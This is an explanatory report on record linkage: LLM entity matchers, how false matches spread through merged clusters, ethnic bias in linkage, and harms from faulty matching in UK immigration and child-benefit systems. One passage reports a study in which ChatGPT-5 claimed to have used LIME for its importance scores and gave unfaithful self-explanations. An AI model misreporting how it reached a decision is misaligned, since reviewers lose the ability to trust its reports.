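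An agency can see how much each field contributed to a classical linkage score. With a language model, the closest equivalent is to ask the model to explain its answer.

### Are the model's reasons the real reasons?

With the default OpenSanctions prompt, the model gave its answer before its explanation, so the written explanation can't have influenced the answer. An explanation written first can influence the answer, but it may still not describe what determined the answer.

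Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, tested explanations from Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1-8B on ten collections, mostly of products. They asked each model to score how much each field had mattered to its decision and to propose a change to the records that would reverse it. For instance, a model that had rejected a match between a Nikon D850 and a Nikon D750 might propose changing one model number.

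The researchers then made each proposed change and asked the model again. When the explanations concerned whole fields, between 63% and 81% of the changes reversed the answer, depending on the model and prompt. In the remaining 19% to 37%, the model was wrong about what would change its decision.

To test the importance scores, the researchers removed the fields rated most important and measured how quickly F1 fell. F1 should fall quickly if the scores are right, so a smaller area under the curve is better. The area was between 0.15 and 0.32 for the models' own explanations, for whole fields. It was below 0.1 for separate programs that find the important fields by repeatedly changing the records and checking the answer.

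The explanations also changed with the prompt. The researchers compared how the same model ranked the fields for the same pair under different prompts, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Claude and Llama often scored between 0 and 0.5, and ChatGPT-5 averaged about 0.6. A caseworker could receive different reasons for the same link if the request were worded differently.

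When Teofili and colleagues asked the models how they had produced their scores, the answers differed widely. Claude described a simple comparison of the fields and said it had not run a formal method. ChatGPT-5 usually claimed to have used LIME, an established technique that requires testing the model many times, but in some answers it called the numbers "illustrative placeholders". Llama gave several incompatible accounts. The researchers concluded that none of the models had used a formal method.

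Claude's explanations appeared much less faithful when its matching decision was wrong, unless the prompt included solved examples. For the other two models, whether the decision was wrong made little difference. If that finding holds for false matches, Claude's explanations would be least reliable when a reviewer most needs them. But the test depends on F1 falling as fields are removed, and it is unclear what that measures when the answers are already wrong.

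A model can also explain a case correctly and still make the wrong decision. In Huyut's test, the models described the relationship between the birth dates correctly in more than 98% of alerts. But qwen3.8-flash-next wrongly cleared 24 listed people, and in 17 of those cases it should have passed the alert on according to its own assessment of the name and date. These were missed matches, but a reviewer could overlook a false match in the same way by reading the explanation without checking that the decision followed from it.

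## How does one wrong match grow into a false profile?

Many linkage programs build clusters by transitive closure, the rule that if record A links to B and B links to C, all three describe the same person. They apply this rule even when they have compared A with C and classified them as different people. Splink forms clusters this way, and so do many pipelines that use language models.

Suppose an agency holds ten records of a John Smith in Leeds born on 4 March 1981, and fifteen of another John Smith in Leeds born on 19 November 1957. On one of the second man's records, a clerk entered only the name and the city. That record conflicts with nothing in either man's records, so the program links it to one record of each man and merges all 25 into one entity.

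A cluster of n records contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The two files, with 10 and 15 records, had 45 and 105 pairs, all of them right. The merged file has 300 pairs, of which 150 (10 × 15) join records of different men. The program accepted only one of those 150, which joined the sparse record to a record of the first man. Transitive closure added the other 149.

How serious the error looks depends on how pairs are counted. Suppose the database also holds 1,000 people with two correctly linked records each. If we count every pair within each cluster, 150 of 1,300 pairs are false, or 12%. In *Probabilistic linkage with graphs*, Lauren, White and colleagues (2026) instead pick one record at random from each cluster and compare the others with it, so that large clusters don't dominate the result. By that method, about 12 of 1,024 pairs are false, or 1%.

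False matches can also spread between rounds of matching, such as the three rounds of rules used to link English hospital records. *A Symmetric Layer-Union Audit of Component Collapse in Hierarchical Procedural Corpora* (2026) cites a warning by Gu and colleagues that combining rounds by transitive closure carries a false match from one round into the others.

### Bridge records and collapsed clusters

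*Entity Resolution in Practice* calls a sparse record that joins two entities a "bridge". The bridge between the Portland and Seattle restaurants scores 0.91 with the Portland record and 0.88 with the Seattle record, and the matcher never compares the two full records with each other.

The paper tested three ways of forming clusters on six collections. It used small conventional models for the matching, not a language model. In the simplest method, each record joins only its best match. The third method, verified merge, was introduced in the paper. Each cell shows precision, then F1.

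| Collection | Best match only | Transitive closure | Verified merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 864 restaurant records | 100%, 1.00 | 100%, 1.00 | 100%, 1.00 |
| 1,879 academic citations | 99%, 0.32 | 91%, 0.89 | 99%, 0.88 |
| 3,054 place records | 99%, 0.89 | 72%, 0.77 | 99%, 0.97 |
| 66,879 academic papers | 41%, 0.42 | 31%, 0.37 | 44%, 0.48 |
| 193,750 song records | 51%, 0.54 | 0%, 0.00 | 23%, 0.28 |
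| 5 million voter records | 50%, 0.67 | 0.1%, 0.00 | 50%, 0.67 |

After transitive closure on the voter records, about one in every thousand matched pairs was correct, because common values chained unrelated records into giant clusters. Transitive closure helped a great deal on the citations, where it joined records of the same paper that the simplest method had left apart.

The paper concludes that transitive closure is safe when precision starts above 90%, but in its own results for place records, precision started at 99% and fell to 72%. The paper also does not explain why precision started so low for songs and voters, when the best matchers in its separate comparison had F1 scores above 0.96 on both collections. All the figures come from single runs.

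One of the paper's two remedies for bridge records is a stricter threshold for sparse records. The program groups record pairs by how many filled-in fields they share and learns a threshold for each group. The threshold can never be lower for sparser pairs. With this remedy, purity, the share of records that belong to the main entity in their cluster, rose from 77.7% to 86.1% for songs and from 97.4% to 98.9% for voters.

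The other remedy, verified merge, first groups each record with its best match. If a link still connects two of the resulting clusters, the program picks up to three typical records from each and compares them with those from the other cluster. If any of these comparisons is rejected, the program does not merge the clusters.

In the John Smith example, the sparse record would join one man's file, and the conflicting birth dates would then keep the two files apart. If the record joined the wrong file, there would be 10 false pairs instead of 150. Verified merge still depends on the matcher, and for songs it did worse than never merging clusters.

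### The same record, a larger cluster

Some pipelines give a language model a new record along with all the records in a cluster and ask whether the new record belongs there. Han and colleagues tested whether the answer depends on the size of the cluster.

They used the French company records described earlier, from 266 companies with at least 17 records each. For each company, sixteen records formed the cluster, a seventeenth served as a true match, and two more records came from other companies with similar names. They then showed each model one, two, four, eight or sixteen of the company's records, described in the prompt as verified, and asked about the same new record each time.

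| Model | False match rate with 1 record | With 16 records | True matches found with 1 record | With 16 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.8% | 25.0% | 22.6% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.1% | 37.6% | 22.2% | 86.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4.5% | 36.8% | 18.4% | 87.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 15.4% | 33.8% | 42.5% | 81.2% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 4.1% | 17.7% | 14.3% | 44.4% |
| Mistral-24B | 0.4% | 24.1% | 2.6% | 62.4% |
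| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.5% | 24.5% | 11% | 71% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.0% | 22.0% | 0% | 53% |

The false match rate rose by 13.5 to 32.3 percentage points in the six open models and by 22 to 24 points in the two Claude models, which the researchers tested on 100 of the companies. With reasoning enabled, Sonnet's rate still rose from 4.5% to 25.0%.

The models also found far more true matches, but mainly because they were more likely to answer "yes" in general. The chance that an open model scored a true match above a similarly named company rose only from about 70–72% to 75–80%. Han and colleagues then set a stricter threshold for the sixteen-record clusters to bring false matches back to their single-record level. Only Qwen3-32B clearly found more true matches than with one record (52%, up from 43%). Qwen2.5-7B found fewer (15%, down from 23%).

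Neither the order nor the length of the list explains the change. Reversing the sixteen records changed the false match rate by less than one point. Repeating the first record sixteen times lowered the rate in five of the six open models.

A false profile probably grows because a larger cluster has more details that an unrelated record can match. Each added record brings another city, form of the name or legal suffix, while the details that set the unrelated record apart stay the same.

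False matches would also increase somewhat if a model compared the new record with each of the sixteen records in the cluster separately and linked it after any "yes". Three open models made no more false matches than this when shown the whole cluster. The other three made more, and Mistral-24B's rate, for example, was 24.1% instead of 7.3%. These models accepted some companies that they would have rejected in every separate comparison, so a reviewer could not trace those mistakes to one bad comparison.

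F1 can improve even when false matches increase. In a simulated stream of 2,572 records with many similar names, Han and colleagues compared giving the models only a cluster's first record with giving them up to sixteen of its records. F1 was higher with the larger selection for all six open models. But for Qwen2.5-14B, precision fell from 74% to 61%, so an agency that chose its settings by F1 would have accepted many more false matches.

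### How one false record admits others

Han and colleagues also tested what happens after a false match has entered a cluster. They started with four verified records of one company and replaced one with a record of a different company, the intruder. They then asked the model about a second record of the intruder. The original and altered clusters both had four records, so cluster size could not explain a difference in the answers.

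Qwen2.5-32B wrongly accepted the second record in 30.8% of cases when the cluster was clean and in 55.1% when it contained the intruder. The rate rose in all six open models, by 16 to 32 percentage points. It still rose by 9 to 23 points when the cluster also contained fifteen genuine records.

The effect was smaller in the Claude models. Haiku's rate rose from 7.5% to 14.2%. Sonnet's rose from 13.2% to 24.5% with reasoning and from 11.3% to 17.0% without it, though the second increase is small enough to be due to chance.

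Later false matches depend on the first, although the usual arithmetic for combining error rates assumes they are independent. Once a person's file contains one of a stranger's records, the stranger's other records resemble something in it, so the file is more likely to absorb those records than random records from elsewhere.

High confidence gives little protection against wrong matches in large clusters. In the simulated stream, when Qwen2.5-32B made decisions about clusters with eight or more records, 90% of them had a probability of at least 99.99%, as did 83% of the wrong decisions there. A rule that accepted only matches above 99.9% would have let those mistakes through. Many of the probabilities had rounded to exactly 1, but the raw scores behind them still differed, so labelled data can be used to set a threshold on those scores.

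### Where the effect disappears

All this evidence concerns companies. The French evidence covers only companies with many records, which together hold about 5% of the supplier records with valid identifiers. For the Czech and Bulgarian companies, whose records had full street addresses, the false match rate did not rise significantly in any model as the cluster grew, and it fell in one model. A single record was usually enough to recognise the company, so the models found 77% to 99% of true matches with just one record.

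Adding street addresses to the French records did not remove the effect, so addresses alone don't prevent it. The effect seems to depend on whether a single record is enough to identify the company. The study did not test records of people, but by analogy, a benefit claim with a full name, birth date and address might behave like the Czech records, and an arrest record with only a common name might behave like the French ones.

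The intruder effect did appear in the Czech and Bulgarian data. When a four-record cluster already contained one of the intruder's records, Qwen2.5-32B accepted the intruder's second record in 67.5% of cases, compared with 2.4% when the cluster contained none. Detailed records can therefore prevent a first false match, but if one occurs, they can make a second likely because the new record closely matches the wrong one already in the cluster.

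The form of the question also affects which errors the models make. When the models had to sort a set of records into groups, as in the method of Fu and colleagues, larger sets led to fewer false matches in most models but also more missed matches. The models tended to leave the new record out of its own company's group. Fu and colleagues found that sorting generally worked best with nine records from four entities. The largest sets in Han's test had nineteen records, so smaller sets might have produced fewer missed matches.

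### Finding and splitting bad clusters

Transitive closure joins some pairs of records that the matcher never compared. *TransClean*, by De Meer Pardo, Hadji Misheva and colleagues, runs the matcher on those pairs. If the matcher rejects them, at least one link in the cluster is probably false. On a large collection of invented companies, a matcher called CLER accepted about 213,000 pairs, and transitive closure added another 69,000. CLER rejected 48,500 of the added pairs when it compared them directly. An agency could run this check without knowing which matches are correct.

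TransClean then looks for the links that hold a contradictory cluster together by finding the smallest set of links whose removal would split the cluster, and the shortest chain between two records that the matcher classifies as different. A person or a language model labels some of these links, and the matcher learns from the labels. The program cuts other suspicious links without having them labeled. Finally, it restores a cut link if the matcher also classifies every pair that the link would imply as a match.

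The researchers tested the method with CLER and DistilBERT, two matchers built on small language models that they trained on labelled pairs. The table shows the results for the invented companies, with 10,000 links labelled.

| | DistilBERT | CLER |
|---|---|---|
| F1 for compared pairs alone | 0.815 | 0.866 |
| F1 with implied pairs included | 0.0004 | 0.872 |
| F1 after TransClean | 0.695 | 0.922 |
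| Precision after TransClean | 94.7% | 98.5% |
| False matches removed | 96% | 78% |
| True matches removed | 36% | 2% |

Before the repair, only about one pair in 5,000 within DistilBERT's clusters was correct, though its score on compared pairs showed almost no sign of this. The repair separated most of the companies but discarded more than a third of the true matches, whereas CLER lost very few.

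The experiment behind these figures simulated a perfect reviewer by taking its labels from the known answers. When DeepSeek LLM 7B, a language model, supplied the labels instead, F1 fell to 0.641 for DistilBERT and 0.902 for CLER. On camera listings, DistilBERT had found few true matches, and the language model's labels led TransClean to remove 88% of them.

The method also detects errors only when the matcher's decisions conflict. If a matcher links every one of a father's records to every one of his son's, the implied pairs all pass and the merged cluster looks correct.

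Another approach examines the pattern of links. If only one link joins two tightly connected groups of records, the groups probably describe two different people. Lauren and colleagues compared eleven clustering methods on record pairs scored by statistical linkage, using data that included 6.9 million South African HIV laboratory records. One of the best methods, Leiden, starts with every record in its own group and moves records between groups as long as this makes the links within groups denser relative to those between them.

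On the South African records, Leiden eliminated 58% of the avoidable missed matches from transitive closure, but only 18% of the avoidable false matches. Precision was already high and rose by only 0.8 points. Much of Leiden's benefit came from keeping doubtful links inside tight groups. Leiden also needs labelled records to choose its settings. Label propagation, another method, does not, but about 5% of its clusters changed across repeated runs on the same data, compared with less than 1% for Leiden.

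Splitting by shape can also separate one person's records. Someone who changes surname and address after marrying may leave two dense groups of records connected by one document that carries both names. A false link between two people's records produces the same pattern.

Other methods combine the pattern of links with human or machine judgement. *Graph-based Active Learning for Entity Cluster Repair* (2024) trains a classifier to recognise wrong links from these patterns and chooses informative examples to label. Wang, Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Adaptive Graph Refinement and Label Propagation with LLMs for Cost-Effective Entity Resolution*, give each record the identity most common among its neighbours, counting similar neighbours more heavily. They ask a language model a limited number of questions, choosing the cases where an answer should help most. This makes one weak link less likely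 to merge two files than under transitive closure.

A simple recheck by the same model may achieve little. Han and colleagues had each model recheck a cluster when it reached four, eight and sixteen records. The model compared the cluster's other records with the first one and removed any that it judged not to match. These rechecks took about a quarter more model calls and did not improve F1.

### Why the copies are hard to undo

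Splitting a cluster corrects one database, but other systems may already have copied the merged profile. *Entity Resolution in Practice* describes the consequence of a false match as "a permanently merged cluster that downstream consumers inherit". These consumers are the people and programs that use the output.

Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, has had this problem with its Person Centric Data Platform, which holds identities from immigration applications. Public accounts do not describe the platform as a language-model system. In *Immigration* (2024), a Home Office answer to a parliamentary question, a minister acknowledged that the platform had merged the data of two or more people into single "identity islands". Staff had found about 46,000 records with an identity issue and resolved over 13,000. A month later, the Home Office said about 0.02% of records were affected, which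 implies that the platform held roughly 230 million.

Dyer, Taylor and Syal (2024) report in *More than 76,000 migrants affected by Home Office database fiasco* that leaked documents suggested the problem affected at least 76,000 people. In January 2024, the Home Office had changed how the platform linked records, to improve accuracy for several million people. It knew that a few thousand people had someone else's passport details on their records, usually through human error, and judged the trade-off worthwhile. A passport number in the wrong file can cause a system to link two people's records, much as a sparse record can.

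The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, opened an investigation in August 2023 after the Home Office reported a data breach involving the immigration database. It closed the case in April 2024 with no further action.

A later case shows how a merged profile can cause problems at several points in an immigration system. In December 2024, a Russian woman in London opened her eVisa, the online record of her immigration status, and found a Canadian woman's details merged with her own. Bancroft reports in *Canadian citizen's personal details shared with Russian woman* that she could see the other woman's email address, phone number and passport details. Officials turned her away from a fingerprint appointment because the system showed her as already enrolled. When she returned from a trip to Russia, border staff told her about the Canadian's immigration history, even though she tried to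 explain the mix-up. By March, the Canadian's solicitor had received no substantive reply, either from the eVisa team or to a formal complaint, though the records were eventually corrected with a charity's help.

To undo such a merge, an agency has to know which original record supplied each detail. If the program kept only the combined profile, staff may be unable to tell whose phone number it contains. The agency also has to know who received the profile, and those recipients have to correct their own copies. Unless the agency records that the two people are different, the program may merge them again the next time it runs.

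A shared record that agencies consult directly reduces the number of copies. The Ministry of Justice is building one, the Core Person Record, for offenders in England and Wales. It uses Splink to link data in real time. A false match in such a record could mislead every agency that consults it, but a single correction could also reach them all.

Correcting a record does not reverse a decision that someone has already based on it. Narita describes Tatiana, who received a job offer and then found that her eVisa record had been merged with her husband's. The Home Office told the employer that she needed a sponsor, although she had permission to stay indefinitely. By the time legal pressure got the record fixed, she had lost the job.

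## Who is most likely to be mistaken for someone else?

Linkage programs make more mistakes about some groups of people than others. Grath-Lone, Libuy and colleagues (2021), in *Ethnic bias in data linkage*, call it "ethnic bias" when false or missed matches are more likely for particular ethnic groups. A program can have this bias even if it has no information about ethnicity, because names, living arrangements and the quality of records differ between groups. Nearly all the measurements come from simple rules and statistical linkage, and none from the large language models tested in earlier sections.

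### Names, dates and addresses

When many people share a few surnames, the effect is mainly more false matches, because two strangers often have the same surname. A surname can also be rare in a country but common in one community. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026) points out that the US Census name tables omit surnames that occur fewer than 100 times. Suppose 80 Americans have a certain surname and 40 of them live in one town of 20,000 people. About 1 person in 4 million has the name nationally, compared with 1 in 500 in the town. A program that used the national figure to compare two people from the town would overstate the evidence from a shared surname by a factor of about 8,000.

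Naming customs can have the same effect on other fields. For example, Randall, Brown and colleagues (2018) note in *Sociodemographic differences in linkage error* that a very large proportion of Vietnamese women have the middle name Thi. A program that treats a shared middle name as strong evidence of a match would be wrong about them.

Families that reuse first names or share an address also face more false matches, as in the earlier example of a father and son with the same name. Twins usually share a birth date as well. The third round of rules for English hospital records ignores names and links two records with the same sex, birth date and postcode, unless their NHS numbers differ. If one twin's record has no NHS number, the rules can therefore link it to the record of a twin of the same sex.

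Twins have more missed matches as well as more false ones. *Linkage of Maternity Hospital Episode Statistics data to birth registration*, a study of English births from 2005 to 2014, found a linkage rate 3% lower for multiple births than for single ones. In the mother-baby linkage that Harron and colleagues evaluated, about 6% of babies from multiple births were linked to the wrong mother, compared with 0.7% of other babies. Confusing one twin with the other can't explain this difference, because twins have the same mother. Prematurity may account for part of it, since errors were also more common among premature babies.

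Transliteration mainly causes missed matches, because clerks can spell one name in several ways. It can also cause false matches, since different Chinese names may look alike in Latin letters. A program that tolerates more spelling variation will miss fewer matches but wrongly link more people with similar names.

Placeholder birth dates increase both false matches and missed matches. *xDup* (Rausch, Chatel and Lueks, 2026) describes how aid organisations sometimes approximate a date of birth because nobody knows the true one. Suppose officials enter 1 January for 30% of the people in a group. Two different people born in the same year would then share a recorded birthday about 9% of the time, instead of 0.3%. If another agency has someone's real birthday, the two dates conflict and a program may miss the match. One remedy is to give 1 January its own low weight, as statistical programs do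 for common surnames. None of the studies described here measured how many errors placeholder dates cause.

Unstable addresses mostly cause missed matches, because a person's old address conflicts with their new one. They can also cause false matches when many people give the same hostel or shelter as their address. The English hospital rules prevent some of these false matches by excluding communal postcodes from their third round.

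People without a stable address may also have inconsistent names and birth dates. *Understanding Housing and Homelessness System Access by Linking Administrative Data* (Messier, Elliott and Seitz, 2025) studied 235,230 profiles from homelessness services in Calgary. Staff took 326 random profiles and found 775 others that they judged to describe the same people. Only 54% of these agreed exactly on name and birth date. Staff thought most small differences were typing errors or short forms of names, while larger ones seemed deliberate. The true variation may be greater, because staff saw only the ten most similar profiles for each person.

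### One rule for two groups

Suppose two agencies each hold a million records from each of two groups, and 5,000 people from each group appear in both agencies' files. A rule links two records from the same group if first name, surname and birth date all agree. Two strangers share a first name 1 time in 50 and a birth date 1 time in 25,000. When two records belong to the same person, each field agrees 95% of the time. The groups differ only in how often strangers share a surname.

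| | Varied surnames | Concentrated surnames |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that strangers share a surname | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 100 |
| True links | 4,287 | 4,287 |
| False links | 400 | 8,000 |
| False match rate | 0.4 in a billion | 8 in a billion |
| Share of links that are false | 9% | 65% |
| Pairs classified correctly | Over 99.99999% | Over 99.99999% |

A link is probably right in the first group but probably wrong in the second, even though the two groups have the same recall and almost the same overall accuracy. Accuracy is so similar because nearly all of the trillion pairs in each group are easy non-matches.

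A statistical program that uses each group's real surname frequencies would give a pair that agrees on all three fields a 91% chance of being a match in the first group and 35% in the second. If the agency then linked only pairs above 90%, it would find 4,287 true matches in the first group and none in the second, so the second group would have missed matches instead of false ones.

Lowering the threshold for the second group would bring back its 8,000 false links. Those records need another field, such as an address or an ID number. Randall and colleagues tried separate thresholds for different groups in four Australian health datasets, and the results barely changed. Their files were easier to link than those in the example, with precision and recall around 97% to 99%.

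Whether the results look unfair also depends on the measure used. Shahbazi, Danevski and colleagues (2023), in *Through the Fairness Lens*, recommend comparing precision and recall between groups when most pairs are non-matches. They usually subtracted one group's rate from the other's and accepted a difference of up to 0.2. By that test, the false match rates in the table are practically equal, although one is 20 times the other, while the precision gap of 0.56 would fail.

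Even with equal false match rates, a group with fewer true matches to find would have a larger share of false links.

### Differences in health and school records

The clearest evidence on false matches comes from Hagger-Johnson, Harron and colleagues (2015), in *Data linkage errors in hospital administrative data when applying a pseudonymisation algorithm*. They applied the English hospital rules to 166,406 admissions to children's intensive care and compared the results with a more carefully checked patient number. The rules wrongly linked 176 records and missed 3,609 true matches. The table covers patients whose records had true matches.

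| Ethnic group | Patients | With at least one false match | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 15,184 | 34 | 0.2% |
| Asian | 2,350 | 10 | 0.4% |
| Black | 1,032 | 11 | 1.1% |
| Other | 587 | 8 | 1.4% |

After adjustment for age, sex, deprivation and hospital, the odds of a false match were an estimated 4.1 times as high for Black children as for White children, and 3.2 times as high for both Asian children and those in the "Other" group. These estimates are imprecise because there were few false matches. For Black children, the plausible range is 1.8 to 9.4. Another 50 patients with false matches had no ethnic group recorded, and knowing their ethnic groups could change the comparison considerably.

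The same groups also had more missed matches. The odds of a missed match were 3.6 times as high for Black children as for White children, 2.4 times as high for the "Other" group and 1.4 times as high for Asian children. A stricter matching rule would therefore have reduced false matches in these groups but increased missed ones, and a looser rule would have done the reverse.

Shared names can't explain these false matches, because the rules don't compare names. Missing NHS numbers, which were involved in 131 of the 176 false matches, are a more likely cause. *Probabilistic linking to enhance deterministic algorithms and reduce linkage errors* found that the number was more often missing for ethnic minorities, foreign patients and people with no fixed address. Hagger-Johnson and colleagues did not test whether this accounts for the whole gap.

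Barboi, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories*, examined statistical linkage in Indiana, using 62,000 pairs of records that people had reviewed. Between 2% and 15% of links were false, depending on the racial group and database. The database seems to have mattered a good deal, since a larger share of links were false in newborn screening records than in the statewide patient network for Asian, Black and White people.

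The researchers' method probably understates the differences between groups. They ran the program separately for each group, which lets the weights adapt to that group's names, but an agency may not do this. They also left out pairs whose two records gave different races, so a false link between a Black patient and a White patient would not count in the comparison by race. They add that reviewers may misjudge unfamiliar names, which would introduce errors into the answers used to check the program.

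Many more studies count only unmatched records. *Record linked retrospective cohort study of 4.6 million people exploring ethnic variations* linked 94.0% of 4.9 million Scottish census records to a health register, but only 83.1% in the "Other ethnic group" category. In the study of English births, over 5% of Black African babies had no link to a hospital delivery record, compared with about 3% of all babies.

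The pattern is common but not universal. *Data Linkage*, a 2010 review, found 14 studies that compared ethnic or racial groups. Seven reported lower linkage rates for minorities and five found no difference. In one Australian study, mothers born in Australia had the lower linkage rate because they more often used private hospitals that didn't record full names. None of the studies described here gives a false match rate for migrants as a group.

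Randall and colleagues point out that a linkage rate can be low because some people have no record in the other database, not because matches were missed. Their study avoided this problem by looking for duplicates within each of four datasets, about 32 million records in total, and checking the results against links that specialist agencies had already made.

Findings on income and social disadvantage were mixed. Linkage was worse for disadvantaged people in Western Australian hospital records but better in those from New South Wales. Among intensive care patients in England, Scotland and Wales, children from the most deprived areas were about as likely as those from the least deprived to have a false match, and less likely to have a missed one.

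In the Western Australian dataset, 5.6% of links involving people in remote areas were false, compared with 0.2% for people in cities. In the other three datasets, remote areas did not have noticeably more false matches.

Consent rules can also create what looks like an income effect. *Linking strategies and biases when matching cohorts to the National Pupil Database* compared two groups of English children. Where families had to opt in, the most deprived London children had 2.5 times the odds of having no linked school record. Deprivation made no significant difference where families could opt out, but Asian, Black African and mixed-ethnicity children were still less likely to have a link.

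### Fairness tests of automated matchers

Shahbazi and colleagues built two tests from real names with random typing errors added. In the first, matchers compared airline passengers with an invented no-fly list, using first name, surname and race. Black people made up 20% of the passengers but 52% of the list, so each Black passenger shared a race with more entries on the list than other passengers did.

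Five neural-network matchers all had a higher share of false links for Black passengers than for White passengers. For Ditto, a small language model, the shares were 31% and 22%. It linked James Brown to "Samanthai Browne", for example. For MCAN, another of the five, the shares were 19% and 5%. The conventional statistical matchers made no errors for either group, so the groups' unequal representation on the list did not make this difference inevitable.

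The second test compared names of academics in China and Germany. Ditto wrongly linked Qingming Huang to Qing-Hu Huang, for example. Of its links, 23% were false for the Chinese group, compared with 6% for the German group. But the researchers had removed 80% of the non-matching pairs that included a German academic. If they removed these pairs at random, restoring them would multiply the German false links by five and raise their share to about 24%, which would eliminate Ditto's gap. A linear regression matcher would still have a large gap, with 56% of links false for the Chinese group and about 17% for the German group.

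The missed matches are stronger evidence of a difference between the groups, because removing non-matches from a test does not change recall, the share of true matches found. Ditto's recall was 59% for the Chinese group and 85% for the German group. The other four neural matchers also did worse on Chinese names, but most of the conventional ones did slightly better on them.

Small changes in the threshold can affect whether a model meets a fairness standard. On a collection of songs, Ditto met the study's standard for recall in every genre at a threshold of 0.60, but failed it for seven genres at 0.65.

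### What language models might change

None of the studies described here compares large language models' false match rates across ethnic groups. Dasanaike reports linkage errors for all North Carolina voters together, although the state's voter file records race, which would allow a comparison. The study's tests of guessing ethnicity from names don't show whether a model can tell one person from another.

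The other evidence is indirect. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) had six models choose between two first names to fill a blank in a sentence. Across 300,000 answers, the models tended to prefer names that were more popular and more associated with White people. The test didn't involve matching records, so it can't show whether such a preference would cause false matches, or for whom.

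Language models could also help some of the groups that older programs serve badly. A model that recognizes several spellings of an Arabic name, or accounts for Thi being a very common middle name, could find true matches that comparing letters would miss. The cross-script tests described earlier support this for spelling, since the programs with language models found far more true matches than the statistical ones.

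Recognising a name doesn't establish who or what it refers to. Dasanaike had an AI agent with web search check 100 cross-script matches, half of them chosen from the least certain quarter. The agent reached no judgement on about a third, mostly obscure entities or names shared by several people or places. A model that accepts more spellings may find more true matches for two people with the same common name, but it may also confuse them with each other more often.

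## What happens when benefits agencies match the wrong person?

Benefits agencies compare their claimants' records with data from tax offices, border agencies and death registers to find people who no longer qualify. If a match suggests that a claimant has emigrated, hidden wages or died, the agency may stop the payment or demand money back. Claimants often learn of the match only then, and have to prove that the agency is wrong.

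Agencies can harm claimants by matching the wrong person. As in the voter checks described earlier, they can also link the right person to an incorrect record or draw the wrong conclusion from correct records. The best-documented harm comes from these last two errors.

None of the harm described here has been traced to a language model. Australia's Robodebt scheme began in 2015, seven years before researchers first tested a large language model on record linkage. The U.S. Social Security Administration's false death records come from mistaken reports and recording errors. Britain's tax authority told auditors that its staff, not an automated system, decided to stop child benefit payments, but that statement doesn't cover the matching that came before those decisions. These cases don't show whether any benefits agency now uses a language model to link claimants' records.

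### British parents who seemed to have emigrated

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents generally have to live in the UK to receive it, but HMRC relies on them to report a move abroad, and some don't. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, describes how HMRC tried to find these parents.

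In a 2024 pilot, HMRC sent the Home Office the names, National Insurance numbers, birth dates and addresses of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants. The Home Office compared them with passenger data from airlines and flagged 4,262 people who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. It warned that travel data alone could not establish where someone lived. Experienced HMRC staff therefore looked for UK wages in payroll records and removed 527 people before anyone contacted them. Other checks removed 79. HMRC stopped payments to the remaining 3,656 and found 61% of them ineligible.

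The larger rollout, which began in August 2025, differed in three ways. HMRC moved the payroll check to the end of the process because it had to use temporary staff and thought the check was too complicated for them. It sent a much longer form to people who had travelled to the European Economic Area. The Home Office searched five years of journeys instead of one, a change that HMRC noticed only after the rollout had started.

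HMRC stopped payments to 23,794 claimants this way. It opened 5,240 enquiries in the week of 20 October, although calls from claimants had revealed the problems by mid-October.

Claimants learned of the match from a letter HMRC sent when it stopped their payments. One woman received hers in September 2025, according to The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands*. HMRC said she had left the UK in March 2024 and gave her a month to prove otherwise. She had been due to fly to Mexico for work, but the trip was postponed and she never checked in.

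HMRC asked for return tickets, bank statements, a letter from the child's school and a patient summary from a doctor. People who had travelled to the European Economic Area received a 14-page letter with 73 questions. HMRC ended the benefit of anyone who didn't reply. At 2026–27 rates, a family with two children would go without about £180 over four weeks.

In late October, HMRC stopped opening new enquiries and ran a simpler payroll check on its existing cases, which automatically restored 5,327 payments. Other claimants could now confirm by telephone that they lived in the UK, without sending documents. HMRC backdated the payments of those it found eligible, but about 7% of them (roughly 1,000 people) still had an open enquiry at the end of December.

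### How many suspensions were mistakes?

According to the latest figures, in a September 2026 letter from HMRC's chief executive to a parliamentary committee, HMRC had closed about 23,700 cases by late July and found about 14,400 claimants eligible and 9,300 ineligible (Marks, 2026). HMRC had therefore stopped payments to people who were entitled to them in about 61% of the closed cases.

Both numbers are uncertain. The ineligible group may include people who lived in the UK but never answered the letter. The number of ineligible claimants fell from 9,600 in February to 9,300 in July, as some people successfully challenged the decision. But the National Audit Office thought that accepting confirmation by telephone had probably lowered the standard of evidence, so HMRC may have classified some people who had moved abroad as eligible.

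Early counts of ineligible claimants were far too low. At the end of November 2025, HMRC had found only 4.3% of the claimants ineligible, a figure that one MP quoted as the share claiming incorrectly. But about a third of the cases were still open. Eligible claimants' cases tended to close first, and most ineligible claimants' cases did not close until January or February.

*HMRC 'must learn lessons' from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud* (Dunton, 2026) reported that more than 8,000 eligible claimants lost payments. This is another low figure. It matches the 8,829 people whom HMRC had confirmed as eligible after an enquiry by April 2026, but leaves out the 5,327 whose payments HMRC restored after the payroll check.

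The pilot was more accurate. Of everyone whose match HMRC investigated, including those removed by payroll checks, 54% were ineligible in the pilot and 38% in the rollout as of April. HMRC attributed the difference to the telephone confirmations. The rollout's longer search period may also have contributed, because an absence several years ago is weaker evidence than a recent one that someone lives abroad now.

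### Wrong person or wrong conclusion?

In most of the documented mistakes, the Home Office seems to have identified the right person, so the 61% is not a false discovery rate for the links between claimants and travellers.

| What happened | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| The claimant booked a flight but never took it | Wrong inference: HMRC treated a planned trip as a departure |
| The claimant flew from Belfast and returned through Ireland | Incomplete record: the data didn't show the return by land |
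| The claimant flew out and came back by ferry or train | Incomplete record: the check used only flight data |
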